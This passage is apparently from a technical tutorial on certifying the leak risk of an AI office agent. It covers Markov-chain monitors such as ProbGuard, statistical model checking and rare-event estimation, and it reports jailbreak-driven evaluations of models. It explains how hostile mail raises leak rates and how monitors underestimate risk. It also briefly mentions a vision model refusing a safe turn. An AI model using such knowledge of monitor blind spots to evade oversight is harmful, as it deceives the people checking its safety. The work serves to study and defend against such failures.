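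The conditioning number $B$ measures this sensitivity. For one unsafe event, it depends on the group of states from which the event is possible but not certain. From each of these states, the agent has some probability of leaving the group within ℓ steps, where ℓ is the smallest number of steps that makes this probability positive for all of them. $B$ is ℓ divided by the lowest of these probabilities. The waiting agent leaves its group with probability 0.002 per step, so $B$ is 1/0.002 = 500. In the four-state office chain, the lowest probability of leaving is 0.3, from Holding, so $B$ is about 3.3. A guarantee for many properties at once uses the largest of their $B$ values.

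For a chain with $m$ states, it is enough for the recorded runs to leave every state $s$ at least

$$n_s\;\ge\;\left(\tfrac{11}{10}B\right)^2\cdot\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}\left[\frac14-\left(\left|\frac12-\hat p\right|-\frac{2\varepsilon}{3}\right)^2\right]$$

times, where $\hat p$ is the estimated probability of whichever transition out of $s$ makes the right side largest. The factor 11/10 allows for the error that smoothing introduces. The requirement grows with the square of $B$, so a conditioning number of 10 multiplies it by 100. The proof in ProbGuard's latest version also replaces ε with ε/$B$ inside the formula. This counts the conditioning number twice, which makes the requirement stricter than necessary but not invalid.

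With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 3,170 visits to Holding in the four-state chain. The agent averages about 0.11 such visits per run, so the company would need roughly 29,000 runs to learn the risk to within ten percentage points. Counting leaks in complete runs would give the same margin for the overall risk with fewer than 200 runs, but the monitor needs accurate risk estimates for every state, which the additional runs provide.

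Wang and Sun calculated that their household agents would need between 530 and 100,000 runs at the same ε and δ, depending on the task. Their experiments used 30 runs per task, so the guarantee does not apply to the chains they learned. The results may still be good, but they only show how well the monitor worked on those tasks.

Even with enough runs, an additive error of 0.1 is too large to give a useful estimate of a risk of one in 10,000. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.0001 would increase the number of runs required for the office chain from 29,000 to about 27 billion.

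The guarantee has changed between versions. The January 2026 version, still titled *Pro2Guard*, took its sample requirement from *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2021). Sun and colleagues left the conditioning number out of that requirement, saying that they estimated probabilities from plain counts without Laplace smoothing. Pro2Guard does smooth its counts, so this reason did not apply.

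Plain counts don't remove the problem either when a chain has loops. For the waiting agent, at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the requirement without $B$ is met after about 60 inbox checks. At that point there is an 89% chance that the first run is still going, with no leak or safe finish recorded.

The wording is also narrower now. Under the old title, the paper described a bounded error "across all CTL properties" (CTL is a logic of branching futures, closely related to PCTL) and said that interventions would "remain faithful to the actual system risk". The theorem in the latest version includes the conditioning number and covers only two kinds of property, reaching certain states and always staying within them. It compares the learned chain with an unknown chain assumed to govern the agent, which is a weaker claim than faithfulness to the actual risk.

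### What the interventions achieved

The household experiments used tasks that could lead to unsafe behaviour. Wang and Sun compared ProbGuard with AgentSpec, an earlier system that blocks actions according to hand-written rules.

| Method | Runs with an unsafe outcome | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| AgentSpec | 19.79% | 59.38% |
| ProbGuard, stop above 0.1 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
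| ProbGuard, stop above 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| ProbGuard, stop above 0.7 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| ProbGuard, re-prompt above 0.1 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent whenever the predicted risk exceeds 0.1 prevents nearly all unsafe outcomes, but it also reduces the task completion rate from 59.38% to 10.42%. This drop somewhat overstates the loss of useful work, because a run can complete its task and still be unsafe. For example, a robot that heats a fork in the microwave counts as having completed its task, even though it should have been stopped.

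Re-prompting is a milder setting that better balances safety and task completion. The agent completed 47.74% of tasks with it, compared with 59.38% without intervention. The "up to 80.4% task completion" in the paper's abstract is the ratio of these two figures. About one run in seven was still unsafe, which may be acceptable for a research prototype but is far above the office agent's limit of one in 1,000.

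In seven simulated driving scenarios, ProbGuard predicted the violation in only one when the limit was 0.7, but in all seven when the limit was 0.3, up to 38.66 seconds ahead. However, in one collision scenario, the learned risk was 47.15% for a nearly stationary car with nothing in its way and 41.58% for a moving one. A limit of 0.3 would trigger a warning in both cases, so detecting the later collision doesn't show that ProbGuard could distinguish dangerous moments from safe ones.

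Wang and Sun excluded personal assistants that handle mail, calendars and banking from their tests of ProbGuard. They argued that existing benchmarks for such agents fix the user's goals and limit variation in the environment, which makes violations easier to predict. They acknowledged that real use can be much less regular. ProbGuard therefore has no results for anything resembling the office agent, and we can't infer from the benchmarks that violations in a real office would be easy to predict.

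Intervening also changes the behavior that the chain describes. ProbGuard learns from runs without interventions. A warning adds new text to the model's context, so the agent may then do something that has no counterpart in those runs. The company would have to record new runs with warnings and learn another chain. Stopping the agent is simpler if it really ends the run, because the company can then treat every state above the limit as an end state and recompute the risk on the old chain. But if the employee rephrases the request and tries again, the old chain no longer covers what happens.

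### States that merge different histories

All these calculations assume that a chain on the chosen states actually governs the agent. With fixed weights and a limited context window, a language model is formally a finite chain if the whole text in the window serves as the state, much like the transcript states in the previous section. But with 100,000 possible words and 100,000 positions, the number of possible texts is

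$$100{,}000^{100{,}000}=10^{500{,}000}.$$

The office around the model also has its own states. After the first few messages, almost no run would return to a state that an earlier run had visited, so there would be too few repeat visits to estimate transition probabilities by counting.

Any usable abstraction therefore merges many histories into one state. This is harmless if those histories all have the same probabilities of moving to each of the other states. If they don't, the next move depends on how the agent got there, which violates the Markov property, so the merged states no longer form a Markov chain.

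Suppose that the office agent leaks with probability 0.001 per visit to Holding if its recent mail was clean, and with probability 0.101 if the mail contained hostile instructions. The predicates do not record which it was. While the company is recording runs, 1% of visits follow hostile mail, so the learned probability approaches

$$0.99\times0.001+0.01\times0.101=0.002,$$

the same value as in the original chain. The computed risk is again 2.15 leaks in 10,000 runs, which is correct for that mix and well within the requirement of one in 1,000.

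Now suppose that attackers discover the agent's address, and hostile mail precedes 20% of visits. The true probability becomes

$$0.8\times0.001+0.2\times0.101=0.021.$$

If the other transitions stay the same, the risk per run is about 22.6 in 10,000, more than twice the limit. The mix of mail has changed, but the agent and its behaviour after each kind of mail have not. The learned chain cannot represent this change in the mix.

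More runs from the old mix would not help. With a million recorded visits to Holding, the company would know the leak probability under that mix to within about 0.0001, but the estimate would still be about 0.002. The sample requirement limits only the error from having too few runs, which is not the problem here.

The merged state makes predictions for individual runs inaccurate even before the mix changes. When the agent has just read hostile mail and opened a confidential file, its chance of leaking is at least 10.1%. The learned chain gives about 0.2%, because it averages over all visits to the merged state. That average is right for the fleet as a whole, but it is about 50 times too low for this run, the one that most needs stopping. A monitor that stops the agent at a predicted risk of 5%, or even 1%, would let the run continue.

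Wang and Sun acknowledge in the latest version of their paper that their PAC bounds do not cover a bad abstraction. This is a large exception for a language model agent, since the bounds apply only after someone has chosen the predicates. A sound abstraction, as in the previous section, would cover hostile mail by assuming a leak probability of 0.101 at every visit. But nobody could get that number from the counts alone. Someone has to know that hostile mail matters and measure its effect separately.

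### Better states and their costs

The obvious remedy, adding a predicate for whether the agent has read hostile mail, only partly works. It splits Holding into two states, each with its own leak probability, so that the company can recompute the risk for any mix. But messages have no field that marks them as hostile, so a program has to guess. If the program misses half of the hostile messages, the state labeled clean has a leak probability of about 0.0015 under the old mix and 0.012 under the new one, so an estimate from the old mix would still be eight times too low.

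More predicates also require more runs. Each predicate can double the number of states, so 20 allow about a million combinations, although many will be impossible. The new states are often rare. Under the old mix, the agent visits the state Holding after hostile mail about once in 930 runs. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, meeting the sample requirement for that state alone takes about three million runs, compared with 29,000 before the split. Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains*, proved that the number of observations needed to learn a chain from one long sequence unavoidably depends on how often the chain visits its rarest state.

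Another remedy is to put memory into the state, for example by defining each state as the last three states of the original model. Ten states then become up to 1,000. But a hostile message may affect what the agent does 40 steps later, and recording the last 40 states would give up to 10^40 combinations. A single permanent marker, such as "has read mail from a stranger during this run", at most doubles the number of states, but it works only if the developer knows in advance which events need to be recorded.

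The company can also test whether its states are good enough by comparing what happens after different histories. In 10,000 visits to Holding under the old mix, it would expect about 10 leaks in the 100 visits after hostile mail and about 10 in the 9,900 after clean mail. That difference is too large to attribute to chance. But 10,000 visits take about 93,000 runs, and the company will find the problem only if it thinks to separate the visits by type of mail.

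General tests of fit can be run without that insight, but they may miss the errors that matter. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a program that fits a chain to an agent's recorded runs. It then compares how long the agent took to succeed with what the chain predicts, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. The test did not reject the chain for any of the seven agent frameworks, with p-values of at least 0.78.

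This is encouraging for predictions about success, though a high p-value means only that the test found no clear difference, and it is weak evidence about leaks. In the office example, two in 1,000 visits to Holding end in a leak, so merging clean and hostile histories barely changes the distribution of success times. The four-state chain could therefore pass such a test and still misestimate the risk of a leak once more hostile mail arrived.

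## Bounding the probability by sampling complete runs

A company can sample complete runs of the office agent and count the unsafe ones without defining states. Computer scientists call this statistical model checking. *PAC Model Checking of Black-Box Continuous-Time Dynamical Systems* (2020) describes it as a compromise between verification and testing, and credits Younes and Simmons with pioneering it. The method treats the agent as a black box. The company records only whether each run contained a leak, so the method still works even though a hostile message may affect what the agent does 40 steps later.

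*Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking* (2017) distinguishes between using such a test to decide whether a probability is above or below a threshold and using it to estimate the probability itself. A safety guarantee only requires showing that the risk is below a threshold, which can take far fewer runs than estimating the risk precisely.

### When every test run is safe

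Suppose the company plans n independent runs and will announce the risk bound ε only if all of them are safe. If the true probability of an unsafe run is p, all n runs are safe with probability $(1-p)^n$. The announcement is false only if p is greater than ε, and in that case the agent passes with probability less than $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. The company therefore needs enough runs that

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\le\delta,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

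At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. This gives the "rule of three": if all n runs are safe, the bound is about 3/n. A bound of one in 1,000 takes 2,995 safe runs, and a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the number of runs needed for one in 1,000 to only about 4,600.

An agent has to be much safer than the bound to pass reliably. If its true risk is one in 10,000, it gets through 2,995 runs without a leak only 74% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, it needs a true risk of about one in 58,000.

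As Zhao, Robu and colleagues explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), the 95% means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It is easy to misread the 95% as the probability that the agent meets the limit. Calculating that probability requires a prior, meaning a statement of what the company believed before the test.

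Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, this observer should assign a probability of $t_0/(t_0+t)$ to another $t$ hours without one. The formula is also a good approximation when counting runs instead of hours. After 3,000 safe runs, there is an even chance that the next 3,000 will all be safe, but only a 0.3% chance that the next million will be.

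### When some runs are unsafe

If the company finds a few leaks, it can still compute a bound with the Clopper-Pearson method. With x unsafe runs out of n, the upper bound is the value of $\bar p$ that solves

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}\bar p^{\,k}(1-\bar p)^{n-k}=\delta.$$

The left side is the probability of seeing x or fewer unsafe runs if the true risk is $\bar p$. Any higher risk would make a result this good less likely than δ. With x = 0, the equation reduces to $(1-\bar p)^n=\delta$, the formula for a test without failures. The solution is a quantile of the beta distribution. *COIN* (2025), which presents a method for deciding which of a model's answers to keep, points to standard library functions that compute it.

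The usual method for a two-sided interval divides δ equally between the two ends. Nazeri and colleagues show that the upper bound after n safe runs is then $1-(\delta/2)^{1/n}$, or about 3.7/n at 95% confidence. The lower bound is zero, so a test without failures cannot show that the agent's risk is above zero.

Hoeffding's inequality answers the question of how large the risk is. It bounds the chance that the observed share of unsafe runs, $\hat p$, is off by ε or more:

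$$\Pr(|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ is enough.}$$

For a margin of 0.001 at 95% confidence, this takes about 1.84 million runs. The table compares the methods at 95% confidence.

| Risk bound or margin | Runs if none is unsafe | Runs if one is unsafe | Runs if five are unsafe | Runs for a Hoeffding margin |
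|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 1,050 | 18,400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,740 | 10,500 | 1.84 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 | 105,000 | 184 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.74 million | 10.5 million | 1.84 trillion |

Hoeffding's inequality needs so many runs because it has to hold for every possible risk, including 50%, where the variance of the results is highest. At a risk of one in 1,000, the variance is about 1/250 as large. But Hoeffding's inequality also works for scores between 0 and 1, such as a judge's rating of how serious a leak was, while Clopper-Pearson only works for yes-or-no results.

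### Stopping when the result looks good

The sample sizes in the table are valid only if the company fixes the number of runs in advance. The Clopper-Pearson bound falls slowly while runs are safe and jumps whenever one is unsafe, as Nazeri and colleagues observed when they applied it to a language model. A company that can stop at any time will tend to stop after a lucky series of safe runs.

Suppose the company plans 2,995 runs and finds one leak. One leak in 4,742 runs would also support a limit of one in 1,000, so the company continues to 4,742. If it finds a second leak, it continues to about 6,294, the number of runs required with two leaks. An agent whose risk is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing if the company stops as planned, 7.6% if it allows one extension and 9.4% if it allows two. With unlimited extensions, the agent is certain to pass eventually.

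Anytime-valid tests allow the company to check after every run. One way to build such a test is as a betting game. To test a limit of one in 1,000, the company starts with a capital of 1 and guesses the agent's true risk, say 0.0002. After each safe run, it multiplies the capital by 0.9998/0.999, and after each unsafe run by 0.0002/0.001, or 0.2. If the true risk is 0.001, the average factor is

$$0.999\times\frac{0.9998}{0.999}+0.001\times0.2=1,$$

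so the capital neither grows nor shrinks on average. If the risk is higher, it shrinks. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 to at most 1/20. The company can stop as soon as the capital reaches 20 and announce the bound with 95% confidence.

Without any leaks, this takes 3,743 runs, about 25% more than the fixed test, and each leak adds about 2,000. But the company never has to abandon a test because of one leak. An agent with a true risk of one in 10,000 is certain to pass eventually, after about 4,700 runs on average. A bad guess about the risk slows the test but doesn't invalidate it. If the company guesses zero, the test needs 2,995 safe runs, as the fixed test does, and a single leak permanently reduces the capital to zero.

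The sequential probability ratio test, which Younes and Simmons used, works with the same kind of ratio. It also has a limit at the other end, where the company stops testing and rejects the agent. This saves runs on bad agents.

A company that tests several versions and ships one also has to divide δ among them. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) does this for prompts that tell a model how to detect attacks. It gives each candidate an equal share of δ (the Bonferroni correction) and computes the Clopper-Pearson bounds on examples that weren't used to write the prompts. A company choosing among 20 versions of the office agent would need 5,989 safe runs per version to support a bound of one in 1,000, only twice as many as for a single version. But if the company fixes the agent after a leak, it has to test the repaired agent on new runs.

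### How far testing can go

In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no feasible amount of testing could establish the reliability that aircraft software needs. They considered a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, which means an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Waiting for even one failure would take 1.14 million years with one system on test and 114 years with 10,000. They added that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

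Butler and Finelli also considered two ways around the problem. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, reaching the target would take 23 fixes, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

The other is to combine several programs that fail independently, so that their small failure probabilities multiply. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The same problem applies to an office agent with a mail filter. Suppose the agent attempts a leak in one run in 1,000 and the filter misses one leak in 1,000. The combined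 risk is one in a million only if the filter does no worse on the leaks this agent attempts. It may do worse, because a disguised document that fools the agent may well fool the filter too.

Self-driving cars face the same difficulty. Zhao and colleagues report that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Prior knowledge can reduce this distance. Under the cautious method that Zhao and colleagues propose, an assessor who is already 90% sure that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million miles, but one who is only 10% sure needs 476 million. A developer of language model agents would have to justify such a belief with something other than the test, and Zhao and colleagues note that we lack the ability to prove the design of a machine learning system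 correct.

Agents can be tested faster than aircraft and cars because a company can copy them and run the copies in parallel. Three million one-hour runs are about 342 years of agent time, but 10,000 copies would finish them in 12.5 days. At an assumed price of one dollar per run, the test would cost $3 million. Butler and Finelli considered a similar case, a system that receives one input a month but that engineers can test in a tenth of a second per input. They calculated that it would need only 16 days of testing, but set the case aside because such systems are not usually real-time.

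*Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) applied statistical model checking to a simulated population in which a language model controlled one member. Twenty simulations took 8,917 seconds, compared with about two seconds without the language model. At that speed, one machine would need about 15 days for 3,000 runs and 42 years for 3 million. Twenty simulations were enough for the experiment because it estimated an average that varied little. They would be too few for a rare failure, because 20 safe runs would support an upper bound of only 14% on the probability of failure.

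Twenty years after their first paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing of ordinary software feasible. Other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test setup and the judge of correct results are trustworthy. The same is true of a language model agent at a bound of one in 1,000, and probably at one in a million if the company has a few million dollars to spend. For example, the test may use the wrong kind of mail even if it has far more runs than it needs.

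Cost becomes the limit again at lower rates. A company whose fleet makes a million runs a day, and which accepts one expected leak a year, needs a risk below 2.7 in a billion per run. The rule of three then requires about 1.1 billion safe runs, or three years of the whole fleet's work, before launch. At a dollar per run, the test would cost $1.1 billion, and the company would have to repeat it for every new version of the agent. To show that a fleet of any size will average at most one leak in a given period, a company needs about three such periods' worth of safe test runs. Rare-event methods try to reduce the number of runs needed by steering runs towards failures.

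Judging the runs costs money too. If a person spent five minutes on each of 3 million runs, the work would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 working years. In large tests, a program or another model therefore has to judge at least most of the runs.

### Certificates for language models

Tests of language models have used far fewer runs. In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) bounded the probability that a model gives catastrophic help, such as instructions for making a toxin, at some point in a conversation. Their main tests used 68 harmful requests from a public benchmark, 28 on chemical and biological dangers and 40 on cybercrime. For each request, they had language models write related but milder questions, kept 100 of them, and linked questions with similar meanings in a graph.

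A program then drew conversations from these questions in four ways:

- It picked questions at random and put a jailbreak, a text meant to defeat the model's safety training, before a question with probability 20%.
- It followed a random path through the graph, so that each question was related to the one before.
- It followed a path that ended on a question close to the harmful request.
- It adapted to the model, tending to move closer to the harmful request after an answer and further away after a refusal.

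In the adaptive method, each question depends on how the model responded to the last one. The bound is still valid because we count whole conversations, and each conversation is a new draw. Wang and colleagues drew 50 conversations for each request and method, used GPT-4o as the judge, and computed 95% Clopper-Pearson confidence intervals. The table shows the median lower and upper bounds over the 40 cybercrime requests for two of the methods.

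| Model | Random questions, some with jailbreaks | Adaptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 39.3–68.2% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 56.5–83.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |

The lower bounds show that several released models gave catastrophic answers in a large share of these conversations. The upper bounds are much less informative about safety, because even a model that gave no harmful answers in 50 conversations would get an upper bound of 7.1%. To lower that bound to 0.1%, Wang and colleagues would have needed about 3,700 conversations for each request and method.

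Each certificate covers conversations that the program draws about one harmful request, using one of the four methods. The choice of method matters, since adaptive questions raised the typical interval for Claude Sonnet 4 and lowered it for DeepSeek-R1. None of the certificates covers ordinary users, attackers with other strategies, or agents with tools. The 95% confidence level applies to each interval separately, so on average up to two of the 40 intervals behind each table entry would be false.

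Another approach is to bound the risk of each turn and combine the results. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) points out that multiplying a worst-case bound for each turn gives a guarantee that shrinks exponentially with the number of turns. If each turn is safe with probability at least 99%, the guarantee is 61% for 50 turns and 5% for 300. The paper gets tighter bounds by grouping conversations into modes and bounding the probability of staying safe within a mode and when moving to another. But grouping conversations into modes is again a form of abstraction, which sampling whole conversations avoids.

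*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for writing such tests. A Lumos program describes how to draw a random prompt and what counts as a good response, and then computes the bound. Wang and colleagues' conversation tests take a few lines to write in Lumos.

Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test two models that answer questions about images from a driving simulator, with 200 samples per scenario. When they asked Qwen2-VL whether a right turn was possible, the 95% interval for the probability of a correct answer was 78% to 88% in clear weather and 3% to 10% in heavy rain. The road was always clear, so the wrong answer was to refuse a turn that the car could have made, although the researchers describe this as a critical safety failure. The certificate covers only wrong answers about simulated scenes of this one type, so it doesn't bound the probability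 of a crash.

Lumos can also combine sampling with exact calculation. In a privacy test, Chaudhary and colleagues asked models to complete a text from the Enron emails with a person's address, and put a random mixture of jailbreak instructions before the request. For each of 50 such prompts, the BEAVER program added up the probabilities of a model's possible responses to compute lower and upper bounds on the probability that the model would keep the address private. Lumos then averaged the bounds over the 50 prompts and added a margin for sampling error.

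Clopper-Pearson doesn't work here, because each prompt gives a probability instead of a yes or no. Lumos uses the empirical Bernstein inequality. Like Hoeffding's inequality, it applies to values between 0 and 1, but it gives a smaller margin when a large sample varies little. With only 50 prompts, the margin is still wide. In the inequality's standard form, it would be about 21 percentage points even if BEAVER had found no risk in any prompt.

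Over ten base texts, the lower and upper bounds on the probability of keeping the address private averaged 52% and 76% for Qwen3-4B, and 39% and 90% for Llama 3.2 3B. Chaudhary and colleagues conclude with 95% confidence that Qwen3-4B has at least a 24% chance of revealing an address. The 24% is 100% minus the average of the ten upper bounds. Each of those bounds holds with 95% confidence, but their average doesn't automatically do so. Each certificate covers one base text with random jailbreak prefixes, not requests for private information in general.

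When Chaudhary and colleagues instead sampled one response per prompt, the interval for keeping the address private was 94% to 99% for both models. They attribute the difference to decoding, because sampling tests the model with its default settings while BEAVER covers all the responses the model could generate. A company that deploys an agent with fixed settings needs to know the risk under those settings. The BEAVER figure is more relevant if the settings might change.

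### What sampling avoids and what it needs

Sampling complete runs doesn't require a model of the agent or a finite set of states. It works for a language model whose weights are secret, and the number of runs needed for a given bound doesn't depend on the language model's size. The judge can call a run safe only after it ends, and the office agent's limit of 300 tool calls ensures that every run does end.

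But the formulas assume that every run is an independent draw from the same distribution. Lumos therefore requires that the tools in a test keep no memory between runs and do not change during the test. An office meets neither requirement, because the mailbox keeps the messages the agent sent yesterday and colleagues keep adding files. The company can restore a fresh copy of the office before each run, but the resulting bound applies only to an agent that always starts in a fresh office.

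The company also has to decide how often each circumstance occurs. With a Markov decision process, it can leave an attacker's choices open and compute the worst case, but in a sampled test a person or program has to choose the hostile messages, and the bound applies only to that choice. In the previous section's example, more hostile mail raised the risk from 2.15 to 22.6 leaks in 10,000 runs. At the lower rate, the agent has about an even chance of completing 3,000 runs without a leak. If it did, the company could correctly announce a bound of one in 1,000, but it could not tell from those runs that the bound would fail once the mail changed.

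## Estimating failures too rare to observe

A company that only counts leaks would need about 1.1 billion test runs without a leak to show that its agent meets a limit of 2.7 leaks in a billion runs. Rare-event methods try to do this with thousands of runs. They make failures more frequent in the test, or infer their rate from less rare failures, and then correct the result mathematically.

Work on this problem for language models began with Wu and Hilton in 2024. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), Wu and Hilton gave small models random inputs and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's first choice. They could check their estimates because the models, with one to four layers, were small enough to run on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) inputs. An event with a probability of one in a billion would still occur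 only about four times in that many inputs.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling replaces the model with an altered version, called the proposal, that fails more often. Each failure then gets a weight, its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. With N runs, the estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}w(y_i)\,\Phi(y_i),\qquad w(y)=\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

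Here $P(y)$ and $Q(y)$ are the probabilities of run $y$ under the original and the proposal, and $\Phi(y)$ is 1 if the run is unsafe and 0 otherwise. Suppose the office agent can leak in only one way, with probability one in a million, and the proposal leaks that way in half of its runs. Each leak has weight 0.000001/0.5, or two in a million. If 500 of 1,000 runs leak, the estimate is one in a million, which is correct.

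The weight of a text output is easy to compute. It is the product, over all tokens in the output, of the token's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal.

The ideal proposal would produce only failing outputs and raise the probability of each by the same factor. That factor is one divided by the probability the company is trying to find, so nobody can build this proposal directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) approximates it by shifting the model's internal activations towards harmful answers. Yang and colleagues report that this cut the number of samples by a factor of 10 to 20 for probabilities around one in 10,000, but the method needs existing examples of the failure.

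Yang and colleagues' own method, Iterative Unalignment, does not require such examples. It trains the proposal by changing the original model's parameters. The training signal can be simpler than the failure. If the failure is gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, the signal could reward the delete command alone. A penalty for departing from the original model makes the proposal less likely to concentrate on a few ways of failing. The program strengthens this penalty when the observed importance weights become too uneven.

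They tested it on 319 events with two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. Most events were the appearance of a particular token in a text of 10 to 50 tokens, because their probabilities can be checked independently. For 50-token texts and probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, about 1,100 samples were enough to estimate the probability within a factor of ten in 95% of attempts. Plain sampling would have needed about 92 million. With the training of the proposal included, the reduction was still about 950-fold.

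The savings were much smaller for more complex events. When three given words all had to appear, in any order, the best saving was 11-fold after counting training, and for the more common combinations the method was less efficient than plain sampling. An office agent can likewise leak information through many different sequences of actions, so these results are probably a better guide to what a company could expect than those for simpler events.

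### Failures that the proposal misses

Now suppose the office agent can leak in two ways, and the proposal makes only one of them common.

| Type of leak | Probability, original agent | Probability, proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pastes a confidential paragraph | 1 in a million | 1 in 2 | 0.000002 |
| Attaches a confidential file | 9 in a million | 1 in a million | 9 |

The true risk is 10 in a million. In 1,000 runs of the proposal, the company sees about 500 pasted paragraphs and, with probability 99.9%, no attached files. It then reports a risk of about one in a million, a tenth of the true risk. The 95% interval is about 0.94 to 1.06 in a million, and nearly every repetition of the test gives a similar result.

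The estimator is nevertheless unbiased, meaning that its average over many tests is correct. About one test in 1,000 includes an attached file, and that single leak raises the reported risk to about 0.9%. These rare, large overestimates offset the underestimates in the other tests. The average would be wrong if the proposal could never attach a file.

Yang and colleagues split the variance into two parts:

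$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{p^2}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

Here $r$ is the share of the proposal's runs that fail, and $\chi^2$ measures how unevenly the proposal amplifies the different failures. In the example, the first term in the brackets is 1 and the second is about 810,000. But all the leaks the company has seen carry the same weight, so it estimates the second term as zero. The true standard error is about 9,000 times the one the company calculates.

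Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage and point out that nobody can certify from observed weights that a proposal covers failures nobody has observed. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) report a real case in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write secure code and compared importance-sampling estimates with direct counts of insecure programs. For one task, the direct count gave a failure rate of 1.2 in 10,000. The importance-sampling estimate was 77 times lower, and the upper end of its 95% interval was 50 times lower. None of the failing programs in the direct count had appeared among the failures sampled from the proposal.

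An unbiased estimate of a failure probability supports a lower limit on the true probability, but no matching upper limit. Because the estimate is never negative, Markov's inequality limits the chance that it is 20 or more times the true probability to 5%. A company that planned one test and got an estimate of one in a million can therefore say with 95% confidence that the risk is at least one in 20 million.

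To get an upper limit, the company could draw each run from either the original agent or the proposal, with equal probability. No weight can then exceed 2. But a failure that the proposal never produces would appear only in the runs drawn from the original agent, so ruling it out takes about twice as many runs as the direct test. The saving disappears unless someone can prove that the proposal reaches every important kind of failure.

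### Copying promising runs

Splitting methods leave the model unchanged. They break a rare event into stages and multiply the probabilities:

$$p=\Pr(A_1)\,\Pr(A_2\mid A_1)\,\Pr(A_3\mid A_2).$$

Suppose the office agent opens a confidential file in 1% of runs ($A_1$), quotes it in a draft in 1% of those ($A_2$), and sends the draft to the wrong person in 1% of those ($A_3$), so the probability of a leak is one in a million. The company starts 1,000 runs, each with weight 1/1,000, and about ten open a confidential file. It pauses these and makes 100 copies of each, with a weight of 1/100,000 per copy. About ten copies quote the file. The company makes 100 copies of each of these, with a weight of 1/10,000,000 per copy, and about ten of the new copies leak the file. The weights of those ten add up to about one in a million, which is the estimated probability of a leak. The estimate takes about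 3,000 partial runs.

This calculation misses any leak from the 990 runs that the company dropped at the first stage. Weighted Ensemble, a splitting method from physics, avoids this error. At each checkpoint, it sorts the partial runs into groups and copies or removes runs within each group while keeping the group's total weight the same. Unpromising runs become fewer and heavier instead of disappearing. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) shows that the estimate is unbiased however the runs are grouped, though a bad grouping makes it noisier.

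One method groups partial answers by the model's internal activations at first and by a harm score later. In one test, a small model continued a children's story, and the rare event was a toxic continuation. About a million direct samples gave a probability of 1.24 in 100,000, based on only 13 toxic stories. With 14,336 samples, one of the better groupings gave an average of 1.29 in 100,000 over 40 repetitions. But the spread between repetitions was 2.0 in 100,000, larger than the estimate. This grouping was about twice as efficient as direct sampling, while grouping by the harm score alone was less efficient than direct sampling.

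Weighted Ensemble's old samples can remain useful when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic and reused their old samples. The reference probability under the new definition was 2.89 in 10,000. Weighted Ensemble estimated about 2.85 in 10,000 with its better groupings, but two methods that had trained proposals for the old definition estimated 1.13 and 1.21. A company that later decides to count blocked messages as leaks would face the same problem if it reused a proposal trained for its old definition.

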